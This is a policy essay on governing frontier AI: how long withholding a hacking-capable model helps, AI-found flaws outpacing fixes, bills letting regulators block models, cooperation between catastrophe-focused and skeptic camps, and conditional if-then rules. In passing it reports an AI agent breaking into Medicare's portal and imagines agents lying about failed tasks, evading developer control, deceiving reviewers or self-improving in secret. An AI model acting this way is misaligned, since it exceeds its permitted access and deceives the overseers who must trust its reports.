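### How long does a head start last?

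The value of withholding a model depends on how soon someone else offers an equivalent. One estimate for cyber capabilities is Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used general benchmark scores and found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

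Both estimates support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the gap is months rather than years. They differ by a factor of two, partly because they measure different abilities. A general index could show open models almost catching up while they were still well behind at hacking, the ability that matters more here.

Raschka's figure also understates the lead of a model that its developer withholds. If a company withholds a model for four months, and open-weight models match it three months after its release, attackers get an equivalent seven months after the model first existed. An average lag may also be wrong for an unusual model. If Mythos Preview was as far ahead of the trend as Epoch AI thinks, open-weight models might take longer than usual to match its hacking ability.

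Neither estimate shows that the gap will stay the same size. Stricter chip controls or better protection against distillation might widen it, and a cheaper way to train models might suddenly close it. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize the second possibility because it would do the most damage to a country that had used the gap as a reason not to prepare.

### Found but not fixed

Few fixes have been recorded in the time defenders have had. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix.

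Some of the other flaws may be recent, trivial, or fixed without anyone recording it, so the true share is probably higher. But it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Much of the world's software depends on a few volunteers, who don't have more time to fix flaws just because AI finds more of them.

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

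An emergency involving the programming language PHP shows what a successful defense looks like. On October 21, the developers of PHP, which an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). News of the flaws leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

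This favors resilience, since defenders found the flaws first, repaired them, and could protect themselves in the meantime. It is weak evidence about withholding models, because the secret that mattered was the flaw itself, and people kept it only briefly. A quiet week also does not prove that every small website installed the fix, so some attacks may have come later or gone unnoticed.

The attacks that increased this fall were mostly unsophisticated. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. These attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and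 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Each side can cite part of this report. Open models did help attackers, as supporters of nonproliferation would expect. But resold access helped them too, so criminals can still use closed models. And if ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, the easiest remedy was available before anyone trained the models. The report doesn't support linking the rise to Mythos Preview, even though October is six months after April, because an attack that used Mythos-level skill to exploit an unknown flaw would probably have been novel. So we also can't predict from the report what will happen when a model that good is free to download.

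### What is the time worth?

The two strategies work best together, with restriction buying time that resilience then uses. The value of this can be put in a formula. If defenders fix a share *r* of the remaining serious flaws each month, the share left after *m* months is:

share left = (1 − r)^m

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
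| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 40% | 22% | 5% |

A longer delay helps only if people fix flaws during it. Doubling the rate of repair does about as much as doubling the delay. Fixing 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month leaves 51 percent after three months, while fixing 10 percent each month leaves 53 percent after six. A government can probably double the rate of repair by funding it, whereas doubling the delay would require developers in China to cooperate.

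The formula understates the difficulty because it assumes a fixed stock of flaws, although programmers keep writing new code and better models keep finding new weaknesses in old code. Some machines, such as old hospital scanners, may never get a fix. Withholding a model also does little good once the weakness it found is public, and repairs can take years when everyone has to change at once. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

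A sensible combination would give defenders a dangerous new model first, pay for repairs as well as the search for flaws, and include people who could never run the model themselves. It would also set a date or condition for ending the restriction, since a delay that nobody uses to prepare harms the people who could have benefited from the model. Glasswing did well at giving defenders early access, but governments have done much less about the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a company can take one signature.

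### Where the strategies still conflict

The question is hardest for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. Three, which include early warning systems and whistleblower protections, should help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth, which includes open releases and wide availability of AI for defense, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

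That advice works for most policies but not for publishing weights. A government can stop funding open models, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Anyone who assigns even a modest probability to catastrophe therefore has a reason to treat the release of the most capable weights differently from the other policies on the list.

A ban on American open-weight models alone would still leave attackers with the best open-weight model, which is Chinese. It would also make American researchers and small companies depend more on Chinese developers. A ban makes more sense if other countries join it, or if an American company is about to publish a model much better than those already available.

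Under licensing, officials decide who can use a model, as the government did in June when it chose which organizations could use Mythos 5. A list of approved users naturally starts with large companies and agencies that officials already know. A rural hospital needs protection just as much but has less influence. Licensing also gives officials power over companies they dislike. Kapoor and Narayanan fear this kind of control and cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an example. Someone who fears catastrophe could answer that without licensing, private companies alone decide who gets a dangerous model, which is hardly more democratic.

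With export controls, the conflict depends on what the government restricts. Chips are physical, so officials can at least count them, though imperfectly. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain his company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Controls on access to a finished model are easier to impose on a company like Anthropic, but they cut off allies who would use the model to defend themselves. Neither kind of control addresses the risk from an American criminal or from an American company that loses control of its own model.

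Finally, resilience requires defenders to adopt AI quickly, which should make a capability skeptic uneasy. An agent with permission to repair a hospital's software could also break it or be tricked by an attacker, and busy staff might stop checking its work. Someone who fears loss of control would dislike giving AI access to power grids, even to protect them. The risk is smaller if the agent only proposes repairs and a separate test system tries them before anyone installs them. Testing makes repairs slower, but a faulty repair that shuts down an emergency room is nearly as bad as an attack that does the same.

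### Who could block a model?

Since the summer, American policy on these questions has relied mostly on pressure and promises. In July, the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for testing models before release, though Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned whether it was really voluntary. At the end of September, the White House unveiled an executive order and an accord with industry. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model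 safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

Three proposals in Congress would replace this with law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests a model and what the government must know before it can block one. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

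| Proposal | Who tests | Who could block a model | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent organizations | The Commerce Department's regulator | Signs of danger, with no binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | The same kind of regulator, by withholding approval | Results that fail to justify approval |
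| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger |

The most important difference is what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to break into a power company and never succeed, which doesn't rule out that an attacker would. Under MONITOR, a company needs approval before release, so a regulator who found this result inadequate could withhold approval. Under a law that requires the government to identify a danger before acting, the same result gives the regulator almost no grounds to intervene. Nobody can prove that a model is safe, and it's often impossible to prove that one is dangerous until it has hurt someone, so the outcome may depend more often on who has the burden of proof than on the test results.

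The earlier July text of FRONTIER, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), was more specific about which dangers count. It covered models that evade their developers' control but excluded the risk from information that people could already find in substantially similar form elsewhere. A skeptic should like that exclusion, because a chatbot that repeats a textbook is no more dangerous than the textbook. But the exclusion would be hard to apply to a model that gathers harmless facts from fifty textbooks and explains how to combine them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July text let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

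SAFE would regulate companies' internal work the most. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so it could have covered the agent that broke into Medicare's portal. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. This power would be very precautionary, since officials could use it based on how fast a model was improving, without evidence that any existing model was dangerous.

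All of this depends on whether the regulator has enough skilled people. Discussing a similar proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass tests before release constrains labs only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. It adds that with so few frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That favors SAFE, provided Congress pays for the testers. An understaffed agency with a veto might be worse than no veto, because it would either approve everything or hold up useful models for months while it looked for staff.

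A licensing law like MONITOR has two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks, because it is precautionary and restricts companies for what others might do. It lacks the third because Congress would have debated and passed it, which makes it easier to defend than the June letter. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. People who dislike licensing may still prefer published rules to a letter that arrives without warning.

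SAFE's 18-month delay before most of its rules take effect is a problem here too. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office describes as targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But if open-weight models remain six to seven months behind at hacking, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best public models almost a year before those rules apply.

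## Do the two camps help or hinder each other?

The bills now before Congress probably need support from both camps to pass. Lawmakers who worry about bad medical advice from chatbots would have to vote with lawmakers who worry about extinction, but activists in each camp have often treated the other as part of the problem. Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that this feud mostly helps the industry's lobbyists. They pointed to a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Congress had passed hardly any AI legislation by then, but it passes little legislation on most subjects, so it's hard to know how much the feud mattered.

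### What two rival teams agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the teams behind both works, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a workshop that July at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

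They agreed on six points of policy, some with reservations.

| What both teams support | Reservations |
|---|---|
| Research on alignment, and controls that work even if alignment fails | Narayanan and Kapoor expect these other controls to help. The *AI 2027* authors expect them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof that a system is safe. |
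| Mandatory transparency for frontier developers, regular independent audits, whistleblower protection, and safe harbors for outside researchers | None |
| More expertise inside government to track and evaluate AI | None |
| The spread of AI products through the economy | Neither team recommends "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". |
| Preventing a secret, rapid self-improvement of AI | Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but say they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. |

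This list is substantial, and the third row alone covers much of what both camps want from audits. But it leaves out licensing, the power to block a release, limits on open-weight models, and liability. Arnold and Toner had drawn up a similar list a year earlier, covering public expertise, better measurement, outside audits and incident tracking, but theirs also included liability. They thought both camps already broadly agreed that developers of unreasonably risky AI should pay for the damage, though most of the argument, over what counts as "unreasonably risky", is still unsettled.

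The two teams also don't represent everyone in the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, and Bender, a more thorough skeptic, wasn't involved in the essay.

### Did their forecasts survive 2026?

The essay also contains shared forecasts, one of which failed within a year. Both teams thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's mathematical proofs of October 2026. People still chose the problems, and mathematics needs no laboratory, so the forecast could hold for longer in biology or chemistry. But if the forecast is compatible with AI proving famous conjectures, it rules out very little.

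Two related forecasts look doubtful. The teams expected AI to remain mostly a tool that couldn't work alone for long periods, at least until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. METR's latest time horizons suggest that AI can already handle long tasks alone. The teams also expected AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically. Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and it is debatable whether that counts as dramatic.

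Other forecasts have done well. The teams thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on nearly all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that test with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The teams also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They imagined an agent getting lost on the airline's website, failing to buy the ticket, then lying about it. That fits the evidence that reliability has lagged behind capability, although a forecast that only says what wouldn't be surprising is hard to get wrong.

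The teams may have met when their expectations were unusually close. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their medians when they published their scenario in April 2025. Even so, they only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Given the team's newer forecast for automated AI research, they might not agree to that statement today.

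Most of the policy agreements don't depend on these forecasts. An independent audit is useful whether AI starts making discoveries in 2026 or 2036. Faster progress makes it more urgent for governments to watch for secret self-improvement.

The agreement on spreading AI through the economy is more fragile. The teams support this spread because AI products bring immediate benefits and teach people about the technology's strengths and risks. This is a good argument for tools whose failures are small and visible, but it is weaker for agents like the one that broke into Medicare's portal.

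The agreement on banning AI control of critical systems could also break down. Although the *AI 2027* team fears catastrophe, it is the side that reserved the right to end the ban. If AI keeps improving quickly, the team may have to decide within a few years what proof of safety would satisfy it.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The oldest complaint between the camps is that talk of catastrophe diverts attention and money from harms that AI is already causing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Because talent, funding and attention are limited, if speculative disasters take a larger share, less remains for people whom AI is harming now, many of them in marginalized communities. Those people must then wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

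The distraction argument is weak where it assumes that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. It might have come from sports or celebrity news, or interest in one danger of AI might have made people curious about others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem for the claim that fear of extinction fuels hype and investment, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. But the paper accepts that some distraction is possible, particularly when people talk abstractly about future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

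Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the argument holds for public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

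The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

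One result did favor the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The data from that experiment make a true drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

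These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers stop caring about biased hiring software, but they can't show what years of such articles do. Participants could also give both dangers a nine, whereas a foundation has to divide its money between them, and a Senate committee that spends the morning on bioweapons has less time for medical chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

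The evidence about budgets and laws is patchy, but it doesn't suggest that concern about extinction diverted much attention from AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction had filled the news, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. Europe delayed its rules for high-risk uses while the duties for the most capable models went ahead, which looks more like distraction, but the official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. None of this shows what funders and lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

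People who fear catastrophe may need the skeptics' examples of present harm to keep the public engaged. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend focusing on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

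### Does fear of AI make people trust it?

Another complaint is that warnings about superintelligence work as advertising. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that the greatest risk from AI is misplaced faith in "extremely brittle systems". If experts keep saying that today's chatbots are six to ten years from superhuman ability, a hospital manager may conclude that these tools are already good enough for limited use in the emergency room. Calling a false answer a system failure gives people a reason to trust the product less, while calling it a deception by a scheming machine makes the product sound powerful and makes it easier to forget the company that built it.

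Salvaggio called the evidence for a path toward general intelligence flimsy and attributed many apparent improvements to design tricks that make users trust a product. That account has not held up, because such tricks can't explain the proofs AI produced in 2026. But his worry about trust also applies to capable AI, since a system that proves theorems can still fail to recognize a heart attack.

Some evidence supports the first half of his argument. Hoes and Gilardi found that frightening headlines made AI seem more capable of causing harm. But people can think AI is powerful without relying on it, and someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone could be less inclined to ask it about chest pain.

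In the biology trial with beginners, only the participants who used AI became less impressed by it, so exaggerated descriptions may do the most harm to people who buy a system for others to use and never try it themselves. Researchers could run a more direct test at little cost by giving half of a group of doctors an article about superintelligence, then counting how often each half accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis.

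Dismissing AI as hype could do the opposite damage by leaving people unprepared. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the investor Roger McNamee tells Woolf that there is "no way to get to existential risks" from statistical processes applied to stored data. An official who believed this would have no reason to prepare for a model that is very good at hacking.

Washington's behavior in 2026 fits this story. If officials had taken such dangers seriously before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, they might have had a better procedure ready than the sudden letter to Anthropic in June. But governments also improvise in emergencies they have long expected. Hospitals leave computers unpatched mostly because they lack money and staff, and a more accurate view of AI wouldn't provide those.

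Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for each is thin. Describing what a system can do together with how often it fails would address both problems.

### Two literatures that rarely meet

Most researchers don't discuss the other side's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from before mid-July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from a collection of AI safety research. They used a language model to score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

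By this measure, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged. Among the other 163 papers, 72 presented both fields' concerns with little discussion of how they relate, 59 tried to connect them, and 32, fewer than one in a hundred of all the papers, attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. Some argued, for example, that fears of losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

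The headline figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper could get the same score because those tensions were irrelevant to its topic. Self-improving AI, for example, may have no bearing on a paper about detecting bias in face recognition. The scoring was also difficult. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but this made the check less independent.

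Co-authorship is similarly divided. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, so the fields could lose many of these links if a few people changed jobs.

The separation wastes effort, because the fields share several problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both study poor benchmarks, opaque models, missing information about training data, and weak governance. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a method for detecting whether a model is truthful may instead detect whether a sentence contains the word "not" or something like it. Both groups are asking what a test result proves, which is also the main difficulty with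 audits.

Safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. A team that studies only one of these harms could make the other worse without noticing.

These two fields match the two worries only roughly. Someone can study discrimination in hiring software without any opinion on how capable AI will become, and many safety papers are about ordinary technical robustness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study funding, so their work can't show whether one field takes money from the other.

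### The fight over state laws

Politicians have cooperated more than researchers, at least against a common opponent. In 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. According to Woolf, the alliance against this provision included Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders on the left, Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right, union leaders, religious conservatives, and 17 Republican governors.

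They had very different reasons. Greene objected that the provision violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wanted to protect children from AI but also wanted Texas to remain a state of "light touch regulation". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, thinks building something greater than the human mind is blasphemous. After a proposed five-year compromise collapsed, the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the provision than voted to remove it, because most of its supporters must have voted for removal once they knew they would lose.

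These allies agreed on who may regulate AI but not on what the regulations should be. That was enough to defeat the provision, since people can vote against a bill for incompatible reasons.

A harder test came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have made the largest frontier developers hire licensed outside organizations to check their safety practices twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

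This offer was tempting for someone who fears catastrophe. It was also less alarming for a capability skeptic than the 2025 provision, because states could still have regulated how people use AI. But California would have lost a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Labor unions and consumer advocates joined the opposition, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The main safety groups rejected the offer too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said this didn't justify overriding the states, some of which had done far more for children and consumers.

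The safety groups gave up a chance at mandatory audits, which suggests they valued the alliance. They also had their own reason to give it up, because the draft would have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

By September, the partners had moved from opposing a bill to proposing what one should contain. Their letter to Senate leaders on September 16, published by ARI (2026), asked for fairly specific measures: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

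But the rules were mainly those of one camp. The letter described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and it mentioned safety requirements for children's chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention. A consumer group that isn't skeptical of AI's capabilities can sign this, but Bender presumably could not. So the letter is better evidence that safety groups can work with consumer and family groups than that they can work with capability skeptics.

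The alliance has done well on state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act still proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". The summer's incidents with AI agents probably also helped. The fight is not over, though. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

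### Thirty-three principles

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition ratified in New Orleans, is the broadest attempt to agree on what AI should be, rather than on what to oppose. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters as different as Bannon, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Yoshua Bengio. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, also signed. So did Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, although in 2023 she had dismissed talk of AI catastrophe as a ghost story.

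Several of the 33 principles could become laws without much rewriting. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and developers would be liable for misrepresenting what their systems can do. The declaration also repeats the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The "Capability Honesty" principle would require companies to describe their systems' abilities and limits accurately, which addresses both Salvaggio's worry and the opposite worry.

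However, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of these principles, so Whittaker's signature doesn't commit her to any particular ban. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said in a note to its endorsement that some provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need more detail before they became policy (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Legislators would especially need to know what the coalition wants on those two subjects.

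The principles can also conflict. The declaration opposes AI monopolies, but it also calls for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and large companies can afford such a review more easily than small ones. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety — and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, wants skeptics and safety advocates to target concentrated power together next, by separating chip makers from cloud companies and cloud companies from model developers. That would address Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of concentrated control, but people who want regulators to watch a handful of laboratories might object that a more crowded industry is harder to supervise.

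### Votes on data centers

Local votes on data centers produced firmer rules than the declaration did. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

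These voters agreed on an opponent and a rule, but the rule wasn't about either camp's worry. Someone who fears catastrophe might hope that fewer data centers will slow the training of frontier models, and a skeptic who thinks the AI boom is a bubble might welcome less spending on it. But a company that loses one vote can look for another town, and residents can still ask its chatbot for medical advice.

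## How can governments choose while the dispute is unsettled?

A coalition can pass a law without anyone knowing whether it is a good one. That depends partly on how dangerous AI will become, which nobody knows. Some policies are worth having whether or not AI becomes dangerous. Others make sense only if it does, and for some of those a government can decide now what evidence would make it act later.

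### A deliberately simple model

The numbers here are only illustrative. Let *q* be the probability that AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. A policy costs *C*. It brings a benefit *S* if AI doesn't become that dangerous and *D* if it does. The policy is worth adopting when:

(1 − q)S + qD > C

| Policy | S | D | C | Worth adopting when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 4 | 6 | 1 | anything from 0 to 100% |
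| Human sign-off on every AI decision | 5 | 1 | 3 | below 50% |
| Ban on open-weight models | 0 | 20 | 5 | above 25% |

Incident reporting costs little and reveals both ordinary failures and near-disasters, so people can support it without first estimating *q*. It would still be worth adopting at three times the cost. Universal sign-off catches everyday mistakes but would do little against a system that could deceive its reviewers. The ban might prevent a disaster, but it wouldn't help a patient using a bad chatbot, and it would take useful models away from researchers and small companies.

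Now suppose the government turns the ban into a conditional rule, which is a restriction agreed in advance that takes effect only if a stated test result or event occurs. The trigger might be a test showing that a model can guide a beginner through making a virus. Say it fires in 80 percent of the cases where AI is dangerous and in 10 percent of the others. Society pays for the ban only if the trigger fires, so:

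expected benefit = 0.8 × 20q = 16q

expected cost = 5 × [0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)] = 0.5 + 3.5q

The conditional ban is worth adopting when *q* is above 4 percent, and it is better than the outright ban when *q* is below 60 percent. The next table shows each policy's expected benefit minus its expected cost, rounded to one decimal place.

| Policy | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 40% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
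| Incident reporting | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Universal sign-off | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Outright ban | −4.6 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Conditional ban | −0.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The conditional ban does well because it avoids most of the loss from being wrong. If *q* is 10 percent, the outright ban costs 5 for an expected benefit of 2, while the conditional ban keeps 1.6 of that benefit and costs 0.85. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 55 percent could therefore both prefer it to an immediate ban and to doing nothing, as long as they agree on the test.

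### Karnofsky's case

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, helped METR develop this idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise an attacker on making a chemical or biological weapon. The attacker he imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent, the developer would have to stop users from extracting the advice and make the weights very hard for terrorists to steal. Karnofsky also sees a case for forbidding the release of its weights, although he would weigh that against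 the large benefits of open models.

He argues that both sides could accept this commitment. People who think the capability is coming soon would expect strong safeguards soon, while people who think it is distant or impossible would expect to pay for little more than testing. Testers would also know what to look for, and companies would have a reason to start on safeguards before they need them.

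Narayanan and Kapoor may even supply some of the tests. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for important capability thresholds. But they don't think crossing a threshold always changes the world outside the laboratory, so they might want more evidence before a restriction took effect.

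Karnofsky concedes that the method works poorly for some dangers, including harms that build up through many small incidents. Those are often the harms that worry capability skeptics. No single wrong answer from a medical chatbot would set off Karnofsky's kind of trigger. Utah's staged checks on AI prescriptions suit that problem better because they apply from the start.

### Anthropic's trial run

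Anthropic tested the idea on itself in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months.

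The company found the trigger harder to judge than it had expected. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a model can help someone in a laboratory. Longer studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

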